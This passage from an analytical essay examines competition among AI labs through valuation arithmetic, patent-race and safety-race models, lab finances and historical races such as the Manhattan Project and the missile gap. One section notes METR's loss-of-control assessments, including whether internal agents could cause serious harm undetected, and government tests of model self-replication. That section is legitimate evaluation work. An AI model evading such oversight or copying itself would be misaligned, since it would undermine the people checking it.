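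### What chance of success would justify the price

An investor can rationally buy part of a company that will probably fail. Suppose SSI is worth V if it succeeds and nothing if it doesn't. Its chance of success is p, success takes T years, and investors want a return of r a year. SSI will also have to sell more shares along the way, which leaves today's owners with a fraction k of the company. Today's shares are then worth

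p × k × V ÷ (1 + r)^T.

With r at 15% and k at one half, the table shows how likely success must be to justify the $32 billion valuation.

| Value of the company if it succeeds | Success in 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 13% | 26% | Over 100% |
| $5 trillion | 2.6% | 5.2% | 21% |
| $20 trillion | 0.6% | 1.3% | 5.2% |

In the middle row, a 2.6% chance of success within five years is enough to justify SSI's $32 billion valuation. But nobody can reliably distinguish a 1% chance of building superintelligence from a 3% chance, and the difference moves the company's value from about $12 billion to $37 billion. The same uncertainty could account for SSI's jump from $5 billion to $32 billion in seven months, since an investor only had to raise the estimated chance of success from 0.4% to 2.6%.

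The assumption that failure leaves nothing is too pessimistic. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in 2025, and a failed lab's staff and chips would be worth something to a competitor. But the assumed prize may be too large, because it depends on the company keeping much of the benefit after others catch up.

Investors also make these estimates one company at a time. If ten labs compete for a single prize and each lab's investors believe it has a 20% chance, their beliefs add up to 200%, so on average they are paying at least twice what the shares are worth. The most optimistic investors usually buy the shares. In 1977 the economist Edward Miller pointed out that this pushes up prices when pessimists have no practical way to bet against a company, and they have none with a private company like SSI.

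Companies that already have customers use the same kind of arithmetic. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) mentions Anthropic's claim to a "total addressable market" of $30 trillion, meaning the sales available if every possible customer bought. That is roughly a quarter of the world's yearly output. One percent of that market would be $300 billion a year, more than four times Anthropic's annual sales at their third-quarter rate. This figure is large mainly because of the $30 trillion estimate, even though a 1% share sounds cautious.

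### Cash and the odds of winning

Outside money also gives the people doing the research less reason to work for the prize once investors own a large share of it. *Cash Breeds Success* (Schroth and Szalay, 2010) adds this problem to Reinganum's model of a patent race.

In the model, a firm pays a fixed cost to enter and then chooses how much effort to put in. If it has too little cash to enter, it gets the rest from an investor who can't verify its effort. Under the best contract, the investor gets a share of the firm's profits if the firm wins and all of them if it doesn't. The less cash the firm starts with, the larger that share has to be, and the less effort the firm puts in.

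In the race between two labs for a $100 billion prize, each lab chose a hazard rate of 0.18. Suppose one lab has promised 30% of the prize to investors, but its owners still bear the full cost of effort. Its best hazard rate falls to about 0.13, while its rival's falls slightly, to 0.17. The first lab's chance of winning drops from 50% to 44%.

A well-financed rival also makes it harder for a firm to raise money. Investors see a smaller chance of being repaid, so they ask for a larger share, which further reduces the firm's effort. Beyond a certain point no contract works, because any share large enough to repay investors would leave the firm too little reason to try.

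Schroth and Szalay tested the model on American drug patents awarded from 1975 to 1999. They treated patents that a company filed in the same week and received in the same week as the result of one race. The patents show only who won, so they had to work out who else was probably competing. For each race they chose four firms that owned important earlier patents and ten others whose records gave them the best chance. They then estimated how each firm's cash, experience and earlier patents affected its odds.

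From 1985 onwards, firms with more cash were more likely to win patent races, except those for the least-cited quarter of patents. Before that, the effect appeared only among the most-cited quarter. In 1995–1999, a firm in a race for one of the most-cited patents had an 8% chance of winning on average. Raising its cash by one standard deviation, a typical difference between firms, added 4.7 percentage points. A similar increase in total assets, which a firm can borrow against, roughly doubled its chance.

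Companies with promising research might save cash because they expect to need it, so cash could be a sign of good prospects rather than a cause of success. To reduce this problem, Schroth and Szalay predicted each firm's cash from other information, including its cash, debts and sales two and three years before the patent application. This method can't rule out that some firms had been better run for a long time.

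The data support the claim that having more cash than its rivals helps a firm, but they don't separately show that a richer rival hurts it. The statistical method used a single number for the effect of cash on every firm in a race. Since the firms' chances must add up to 100%, anything that raises one firm's chance automatically lowers the others'.

All the firms were also publicly traded. Schroth and Szalay suspect that cash matters even more for private companies and startups, which have fewer ways to borrow. That seems likely for AI labs, whose researchers can do little without expensive chips. But investors can check a bill for chips much more easily than a chemist's effort, so part of the problem in their model is milder for AI.

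### Raising money as a competitive move

If a lab's odds depend on how much cash it has relative to its rivals, it has a reason to raise more than it needs this year. The money pays for research and makes rivals look like worse investments. Raising it may also leave investors with less to give those rivals.

One way to raise the money is an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion on November 19, 2026, beating the $75 billion record that SpaceX, the owner of a rival lab, had set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI had put off its own, probably until 2027 (Barmann, *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*, 2026). Anthropic was the only company left on what had been a busy autumn calendar of technology IPOs (KSL, *Analysis-Anthropic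 IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others*, 2026). Others were waiting for a better moment, which may not come soon.

Karpf criticizes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the timing of the IPO, because Amodei had published an essay in September calling for slower AI development. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". A less damning explanation is that a lab that wants everyone to slow down together still falls behind if it alone stops raising money. But a lab that only wanted to win would also keep raising money, so the IPO is weak evidence of Amodei's motives.

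Schroth and Szalay assumed that firms can't see how their rivals finance each project, but AI labs often announce their financing. A weaker rival that sees a lab's cash and long contracts may conclude that the lab will not quit, and in some of the race models that belief is enough to make the rival drop out.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

In the investor's formula, p is a fact about the world that investors try to estimate. Sociologists who study expectations point out that such estimates can change p. If enough people believe a technology is coming, they pay for it and train for it, which makes the technology more likely to arrive.

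Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described the process in the 1990s. Researchers promise what a technology will do, and use that promise to win money and time to develop it. Others, such as suppliers and governments, then build equipment and write programmes that depend on the promise. By then the researchers have to deliver what they had only said was possible, and competitors feel they must join in because everyone else has. In their 2006 review of this research, Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente stressed that expectations help to coordinate people who have never agreed on a common plan.

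A standard example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years. Chip companies began to use the forecast as a timetable, although it was not a law of nature. Equipment makers designed machines for the chips on the timetable, and software companies wrote programs for computers that were not yet on sale. From the 1990s the industry published detailed roadmaps of what had to be ready by when. A chip company that privately expected slower progress still had to keep up, because if its forecast was wrong, its next product would be obsolete when it went on sale.

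Doubt has been expensive in AI as well. Anthropic bought chips cautiously, so it ran short in the spring of 2026. By the third quarter it was paying extra to get them at short notice, and it had signed very large contracts for later years.

But expectations are not always enough. Chip companies also expected processor speeds to keep rising. In 2004 Intel cancelled its planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4, largely because faster chips were getting too hot, and the industry had to switch to putting several processors on each chip. High expectations also failed to make supersonic airliners a good business. Moore's law is famous partly because it worked, so it is a poor guide to how often shared promises come true.

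It is also hard to tell whether a promise helped produce the progress it described or only predicted it. Moore may have foreseen advances that engineers would have made anyway. To find out, a researcher would need to compare equally feasible technologies that attracted different amounts of hype, but it is very difficult to show that two technologies were equally feasible when one was never funded.

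Moore's law was easier to check than a promise of AGI, because anybody could count the components on the latest chip and see whether the industry was on schedule. AI companies have measurable results, including sales (though SSI has no sales), but investors can't tell from good results today how many steps remain.

### What the labs earn and what they owe

A large AI lab may need money to meet contracts it has already signed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes an estimated $150–175 billion in compute payments.

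The business behind these promises is growing quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit in the second quarter. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of what it owed the lenders, but this increase did not use up cash.

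OpenAI's losses are growing. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) puts OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion, so the company spent about two dollars for every dollar it took in. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had barely changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026).

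Long contracts make it expensive to slow down. Suppose a lab earns $70 billion a year and spends $60 billion on chips under long contracts and $8 billion on everything else, leaving a profit of $2 billion. If it delays a new model to do more safety testing and loses a fifth of its revenue to rivals, it still owes the full $60 billion for chips, and its profit becomes a $12 billion loss. Now suppose a second, otherwise identical lab rents its chips at short notice. It pays 20% more for them, so it loses $10 billion a year even without a delay. If it delays and loses a fifth of its revenue, it can return a fifth of its chips, and its loss falls slightly to $9.6 billion.

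| | Profit in a normal year | Profit in a slow year |
|---|---|---|
| Long contracts | $2 billion | −$12 billion |
| Short-term rental | −$10 billion | −$9.6 billion |

Slowing down costs the first lab $14 billion and the second nothing. But the second lab pays so much for its flexibility that it loses money every year, so a lab that doesn't expect to slow down will sign the long contracts. Those contracts then give it a strong reason not to slow down. These numbers are made up, but Anthropic describes a similar choice. It blamed its operating loss mainly on short-term compute, which it said "currently costs significantly more", and plans to replace that compute with long-term capacity.

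The first lab could reduce its loss by renting out its spare chips. That works while chips are scarce and the other labs are still racing. If all the labs slowed down at once, or investors lost interest in all of them, few others would want to rent the chips.

### Running out of money before the finish

Investors became more doubtful in the autumn of 2026. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, an index full of technology companies, fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026). *Anthropic forges ahead with its IPO even as AI fears mount* (Condon, 2026) lists rising financing costs, Democrats' promises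 to crack down on the industry, and fears of a bubble.

Anthropic still sold its shares at $83 each, and they closed the first day at $97.17. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (The Straits Times, 2026) valued the company at about $1.75 trillion at that price, while *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) put it at $1.3 trillion. These valuations imply 18 billion and 13.4 billion shares, so they probably differ over whether to count shares promised but not yet issued. *Anthropic's IPO Is Cratering* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that there had been rumours of up to $2 trillion before the IPO. Pessimists could also sell the shares now that they were publicly traded, and the price fell more than 6% before the market opened the next morning (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic shares slide as AI selloff tests record IPO debut*).

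None of this put Anthropic in immediate danger. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before the IPO added $81 billion. Of its $895 billion in commitments, $70 billion was due within 12 months, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Paying the rest depends much more on growth. If revenue stalled, the company would have to sell more shares to meet its commitments, and twice as many if the share price halved.

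A squeeze could spread because the companies finance one another. Nvidia has invested in SSI, which will use Nvidia's chips. If investors stopped believing in superintelligence, Nvidia could lose both the value of its stake and a customer. Something similar happened around 2001 to Lucent, a telephone equipment maker that had lent customers money to buy its products. Many of those customers went bankrupt, and Lucent lost both the loans and the sales.

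A moderate drop in funding would probably reduce the number of competitors without ending the race. Labs with large losses and no product would drop out first, while Google could keep paying for its work from its own profits. The race would end only if confidence fell so far that even the rich companies cut their research.

A lab's investors need to be right about when AGI will arrive as well as whether it can be built, because funding could collapse first. If AGI has a hazard rate of H and a general collapse in funding has a hazard rate of q, the chance that AGI comes first is H ÷ (H + q). Suppose q is 10% a year. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within a year, H is about 0.69 and the chance that it comes first is 87%. If it has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, H is about 0.03 and the chance is 22%.

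The field has run short of money before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical report on AI for Britain's Science Research Council, and most of the country's AI research lost its funding. In the late 1980s the market for specialised AI computers collapsed. There was no winner either time, and many researchers moved to other subjects. A few kept working on neural networks with small budgets, and the present contest grew out of their work. If money ran short again, today's labs would leave behind published methods and trained models, but their chips would be out of date within a few years.

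## What competitors know about each other's progress

An AI lab's rivals have to decide how hard to compete using much poorer evidence than its investors, who can ask to see its results. Before a product exists there are no sales to count, and the best version usually stays inside the organisation that built it.

Competitors also have reasons to mislead each other. A leader may hide its progress so that rivals don't speed up or copy it, while a laggard may exaggerate so that rivals give up or investors keep funding it. Rivals may still infer secret work from a lack of publications. In 1940 American physicists began to withhold their papers on nuclear fission. Two years later the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on the subject, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

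### The German bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Germany had some of the world's best physicists, including Werner Heisenberg, and after taking over Czechoslovakia's uranium mines it stopped selling the ore. Albert Einstein pointed out the halt in sales to President Franklin Roosevelt in a letter of August 1939.

The German army did start a research programme that year. But in early 1942 it concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and handed the work to a civilian research council. Heisenberg and a few dozen others went on trying to build a reactor. Their last attempt, in a rock cellar at Haigerloch in early 1945, used 1.5 tons of uranium and never sustained a chain reaction. The Americans had achieved one in December 1942, and at its peak their project employed about 130,000 people.

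For almost three years, the Americans were racing a competitor that had more or less dropped out. British intelligence suspected this by early 1944, but Groves, who headed the American project, wanted better proof. He had helped set up the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for German research. In November 1944 they reached Strasbourg and found papers left behind by the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, read them and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near having one. He couldn't rule out a second, hidden team from the papers alone, so the mission kept searching until it had found and dismantled the Haigerloch reactor the following April.

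The Germans had misjudged the race too. In the summer of 1945 the Allies held ten of their scientists in an English country house fitted with hidden microphones. Heisenberg had assumed that Germany was ahead, and when the prisoners heard about Hiroshima, he at first refused to believe the news.

By the time Goudsmit read the Strasbourg papers, the leaders of the American project had other reasons to finish. The United States was still fighting Japan. It had also spent a great deal of money, and in March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war production, warned Roosevelt that Congress would investigate if nearly $2 billion produced nothing. Groves also had the Soviets in mind, according to the *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article by Joseph Rotblat. Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, remembered Groves saying over dinner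 in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat admitted he might not have the exact words, but Groves said something similar under oath in 1954.

Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. He began to doubt the German threat when he saw how long the work was taking even the Americans. In the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls that he stayed because he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that they had given up on building a bomb, he resigned and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

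Rotblat asked other scientists why they had stayed on the atomic bomb project. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations would turn out to be right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let somebody else decide how to use what they made.

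This is one man's account of colleagues he disagreed with. But if it is roughly right, news about Germany could not have changed many minds, because none of these reasons depended on what the Germans were doing. Security officers also stopped Rotblat from spreading the news by insisting that he tell nobody why he was leaving. He let people think he was worried about his wife in Poland.

Better intelligence might have made more difference in 1942, before the Americans had built their factories. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Einstein as saying later that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb".

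### The missile gap

Unlike the Germans with their bomb programme, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev deliberately tried to frighten the Americans with his missiles. On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Over the next few years, Americans produced some remarkably high estimates of how many missiles the Soviets had or would soon have.

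| Date | Source | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | US intelligence estimate | Up to 10 prototypes by mid-1958 to mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | US intelligence estimate | 100 in 1960, perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| October 1959 | Joseph Alsop, newspaper columnist | 1,500 by 1963 |
| Early 1960 | US Air Force representatives | More than 800 by 1963 |
| September 1961 | US intelligence estimate | No more than 25 |
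| 1961 | Actual number | 4 or 10, depending on the count |

The August 1958 figures described what the Soviet Union had the factories and engineers to build, but they were easy to mistake for a production forecast. The Soviets had decided to wait for a better missile rather than make many of their first ICBM, which took up to 20 hours to prepare for launch and was therefore an easy target.

President Dwight Eisenhower had good reason to doubt the missile gap, because American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956 and had found hardly any missiles. But the flights were secret and illegal, so he would not show the public his evidence, and the head of the Air Force's bombers argued that the missiles were in places the planes had not photographed. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and won. Within weeks of taking office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara,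 looked at pictures from the new Corona satellites and told reporters that if there was a gap, it favoured the United States. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the 1961 totals at 40 American ICBMs and four Soviet ones, while another count puts them at 57 and 10.

The Americans did not give up, even if Khrushchev had hoped they would. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the United States had built over 1,000 ICBMs by 1965, and they attribute the build-up to the belief that it was behind. That can only be part of the explanation, because nearly all of these missiles came after the American government had learned that it was not behind. President Lyndon Johnson admitted in 1967 that "we were building things we didn't need to build." As with the bomb, fear of a rival helped to start an effort that continued after the fear had gone.

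### Knowing how strong a rival is

Emery-Xu and colleagues asked whether a dangerous race becomes safer when the competitors can see each other's capabilities. In their model, two states compete to build a risky new technology. Each has a capability, x, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 to 1. Safety reduces performance, so each state competes with k = x − s. The winner uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves both states with nothing.

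Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a winner that succeeds safely is worth 1 − η, where η measures how much each state hates losing to the other. State 1's chance of winning is

e^(mk₁) ÷ (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state that performs 0.1 better than its rival has a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, a 65% chance when m is 6, and an 88% chance when m is 20.

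If each state knows only its own capability, weak states cut corners because they probably can't win otherwise, while strong ones can be careful and still have a good chance of winning. If capabilities are public, the gap between the two states matters more. A state that is far behind gains little from recklessness, so the leader can be careful too. When two states are almost level, each can hope to win by being slightly less safe than the other, so both keep cutting precautions until few are left.

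The collapse is worst if the better performer always wins. When η is 0.9, a leader can be completely safe if its capability is 0.9 higher than its rival's. With a lead of 0.45 it chooses a safety level of 0.5, and with a lead of 0.1 it chooses 0.11, which means an 89% chance of disaster if it wins.

Public information can therefore raise or lower the danger. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, it is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is higher. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already found that information can raise the danger, but in their model the better performer always won. The race is never more dangerous when states don't know even their own capability than when each knows its own, because a state that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has less reason to gamble.

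Some history fits the model. Sputnik publicly showed the Americans that they were slightly behind, and they hurried. Their first attempt to launch a satellite failed in December 1957, and they succeeded in January 1958. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons from 1979 onwards without setting off a race with its neighbours.

The missile gap fits the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues less well, although they use it as an example. In the model, states may not know each other's capability, but they know the range it could fall in and how likely each value is, and no state can lie about its own. In 1957 the Americans were badly wrong about Soviet capability, partly because Khrushchev deliberately misled them.

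### Knowing whether a rival has stopped

A competitor might also want to know whether its rival is still developing the technology. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that develop a technology at the same speed and can each stop permanently at any time. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm continues, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, that risk is gone and they keep earning from what they have built.

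Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year. If its rival had already stopped, the firm would continue only until the hazard rate of disaster reached 50% a year. If that hazard starts at 10% and grows at a rate of 40% a year, the firm would stop after about four years. When the firms can see each other perfectly, both stop at that point. Either can safely stop first, because the other will notice at once and would rather stop than continue alone.

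If news of a stop arrives after an unpredictable delay, a firm that stops first falls behind and still faces the risk of disaster until its rival finds out. The value of stopping first therefore depends on the delay. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the discount rate is 10% and the technology is already so dangerous that racing for another year brings a 63% chance of disaster. If both firms stop at once, each one's future is worth ten years of its current profits. If both race forever, it is worth 1.2 years of those profits.

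| Average delay before the rival finds out | Value of stopping first, in years of current profit |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 1 month | 9.1 |
| 1 year | 4.7 |
| 15 years | 1.2 |
| 30 years | 1.0 |

A firm does better by stopping first than by racing forever if the average delay is under 15 years. Most industries could meet that condition, so monitoring doesn't have to be very good if each firm is confident that the other will respond sensibly.

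Stopping is much harder if each firm suspects that the other will never stop, whatever it sees. Suppose each thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. They could agree to stop on a particular date, but each would be tempted to carry on until it saw the other stop. If news travels slowly, carrying on is dangerous because disaster may come first, so the agreement can hold. If news travels somewhat faster, waiting to check is less dangerous, so both firms wait and neither stops. If news travels faster still, a firm can risk stopping first, because a willing rival will soon follow.

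In the example, an agreed date can work if news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, even two willing firms always race until disaster. If it takes less than seven months, stopping becomes possible again. Better monitoring that cut the delay from three years to one would therefore make things worse.

This trap disappears if there is an even chance that the rival is willing to stop. So little trust and such slow news are enough because racing is close to suicidal in this example. If the danger were smaller, the firms would need faster news. The example also assumes that firms can't restart once they have stopped, whereas a real AI lab could pause for a year and then resume.

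### What AI labs can see

AI labs know a lot more about each other than the wartime physicists did. The best evidence is usually a released model, because a rival can buy access and test it. But a release shows only what the lab chose to sell, and labs differ in what they choose. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* warned in late 2025 that OpenAI seemed to dominate one set of measurements partly because it was willing to release models that spend a long time working on an answer, while Anthropic and Google rarely released such models.

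Benchmark scores make releases easier to compare and can show when the whole field speeds up or slows down. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the previous two. Scores are less reliable for judging exactly how close two labs are, because developers can tune their models to the public tests.

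Chip purchases are much harder to fake than a good score because they cost billions of dollars. Like the estimates of Soviet factories, though, they show what a rival could do but not whether its ideas are any good. Anthropic had to publish its compute bill when it sold shares to the public, so going public informs competitors as well as investors.

New employees bring secrets from their old labs, and a burst of hiring in one speciality suggests where a lab is heading. Leaks can be more specific, but the person leaking may want the company to look stronger or weaker than it is. Boasts are the least useful, because a company can make them regardless of its progress. Safe Superintelligence announced that its research was worth scaling, but it could have said this whether it was one year or thirty years from superintelligence.

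Outside evaluators can check some of these claims. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models from March 2023 to September 2026. METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic, and the other three, all on Chinese models, without the developers' involvement. None covers a model from Google or Meta. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers simplified versions of AI research and of self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers. A lab can learn from these evaluations how capable a rival's model is, but only if the evaluators have access to it.

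### Models that stay inside the company

Labs often have better models than the ones they sell. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In July 2025 it announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release a model with that ability for many months.

There is little public evidence for 2026. METR has proposed that labs help it answer three questions about their internal development: what incidents their internal AI agents have caused, whether those agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and how much AI is speeding up the labs' research. METR had carried out two rounds of risk assessment by October 2026. Its earlier estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate is useful evidence about the third question. But the estimate doesn't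 show how far Anthropic's internal models are ahead of its released ones, because a lab can progress quickly and release every model immediately, or progress slowly and keep its best model for a year.

The leading labs are close enough that even a short delay in releasing a model can reverse their apparent order. Suppose one lab reaches a certain level of capability in January and releases the model in July, while its rival reaches that level in April and releases in May. Outsiders will think the rival is two months ahead, although it was three months behind.

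When research speeds up, the same delay in learning about a competitor's work hides more progress. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that longer delays make mutual restraint harder to sustain.

### When openness calms a race

Openness is most likely to calm a race when it shows early on that a feared rival is far behind, before the project has acquired other purposes. The Strasbourg papers and the Corona photographs both came too late to have that effect. Openness can also help competitors who would all rather stop, if they trust each other enough and can see each other stopping.

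Information about a rival's progress is more likely to intensify a race when it shows that the competitors are almost level and when they believe a small lead will decide the result. It can also intensify a race by proving that the technology is possible. Stalin had been running a modest atomic programme, and two weeks after Hiroshima he gave it priority over almost everything else.

By this standard, AI labs are in an awkward position because they are only months apart. That has probably mattered less than it might have, since a lead of a few months has never been decisive and the labs behind have usually caught up. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' terms, m has been low. If the labs come to believe that the first to automate its research will gain a permanent lead, the same published benchmark score could make them much more reckless.

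Ideally, a lab could show its rivals that it had stopped a dangerous project without revealing how far the project had got. That would be hard, because an inspector who knows enough about the lab's computers to confirm that the work has stopped may also learn a good deal about the earlier work.

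## Why rivals accept danger in order to go faster

A lab that delays a new model to test its safety gives its rivals time to catch up. If it skips the tests and nothing goes wrong, it may get the rewards of being first. If something goes badly wrong, its rivals and everyone else share the harm, so the lab weighs all of its gain from hurrying against only part of the harm it risks.

Suppose five labs are racing for a prize of $100 billion. A disaster would cost each lab $100 billion and the rest of the world $10 trillion. By skipping a test, a lab raises its chance of winning by two percentage points, which is worth $2 billion, and raises the chance of disaster by one point. The expected harm is $105 billion, but the lab's own share is only $1 billion, so it skips the test. The other four labs do the same, so none gains an advantage, and each now faces an expected loss of about $5 billion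 from the added risk of disaster.

Some dangers fall mainly on the competitor that hurries. In January 1967 three American astronauts died in a fire during a launch rehearsal for the first crewed Apollo flight. That April the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when Soyuz 1's parachute failed. Both programmes had pressed ahead despite known faults in their spacecraft, and neither flew another crew for at least 18 months.

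In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone. Arthur Compton, who directed much of the early research, later wrote that it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. Hans Bethe's calculations soon showed that such a fire was practically impossible, so Compton never had to make that choice.

### Trading safety for position

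*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of trading safety for speed. As in Emery-Xu and colleagues' contest between two states, safety reduces performance and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. Among n teams, the one with the highest c − s always wins, where c is a team's capability and s is the chance that its AI works safely. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. On average, winning is worth s and losing is worth (1 − e) times the winner's s, where e is the "enmity" between teams. When e is 1, a team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

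The number µ measures how much capability matters. When µ is 1, a team gains as much from dropping all its precautions as from the largest possible lead in capability.

When two teams compete with µ and e both equal to 1, and neither knows even its own capability, both end up choosing a safety level of 0.5. If both start at the same safety level, s, a team that cuts its own by 0.01 raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 51%. A win is worth s, so the cut adds 0.01 × s to the team's expected payoff. It also makes the wins the team would have had anyway slightly more dangerous, which subtracts 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. A team therefore gains by cutting whenever s is above 0.5. At 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% and each team expects a payoff of 0.25, although each would have expected 0.5 if both had stayed completely safe. The general formula for n teams is s = µ ÷ (en), up to a maximum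 of 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of s = x ÷ (en − e + 1), which here is x ÷ 2, so weaker teams take larger risks. The winner's capability averages 2/3, so its safety level averages 1/3 and the chance of disaster is 67%.

If all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the gap in capability, Δ, between the best two teams. The second team can overtake a leader with safety level s only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can remove the incentive to overtake by choosing s = Δ ÷ e, which makes these two values equal. The average gap in this example is 1/3, so the chance of disaster is again 67%.

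The table shows how the chance of disaster changes with the other numbers.

| Teams | µ | e | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity always makes the race safer. An enmity of 1 means that a team considers losing to a rival as bad as causing a disaster. Compton's enmity towards Germany was below 1, since he would rather have lost than caused the disaster. The race is also safer when skill matters more, because teams then gain less by cutting corners.

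Extra teams usually add danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With µ at 6 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams gamble under these conditions, and a weak team is very unlikely to beat four others.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that the same model also fits a disaster short of extinction, as long as every competitor loses equally. This could happen if governments responded to the disaster by banning the technology completely.

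### When labs share a fixed supply of resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Resources put into speed improve a firm's chance of building AGI first, while those put into safety make disaster less likely but delay AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off.

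A simpler example, not theirs, shows how this can happen. Suppose N labs share a fixed pool of chips and researchers equally, and each puts a fraction, a, of its share into speed and the rest into safety. A lab's chance of being first is proportional to what it spends on speed. If it is first, the chance of disaster is also a, so a winner that spends nothing on safety is certain to cause one. Winning safely is worth $100 billion, losing to a safe winner is worth nothing, and a disaster costs every lab $100 billion. When each lab makes its best choice given what the others do, a = (N − 1) ÷ (3N − 1).

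| Labs | Share spent on speed, and chance of disaster | Each lab's expected result | Result for a lab that drops out alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | +$20 billion | $0 |
| 3 | 25% | $0 | −$20 billion |
| 4 | 27% | −$9 billion | −$25 billion |
| 5 | 29% | −$14 billion | −$27 billion |

With four or more labs, each would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a lab that leaves a five-lab race still faces the danger from the other four and gives up its chance of the prize, so it stays. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda likewise explains that a disaster would hit the firms whether they took part or not, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

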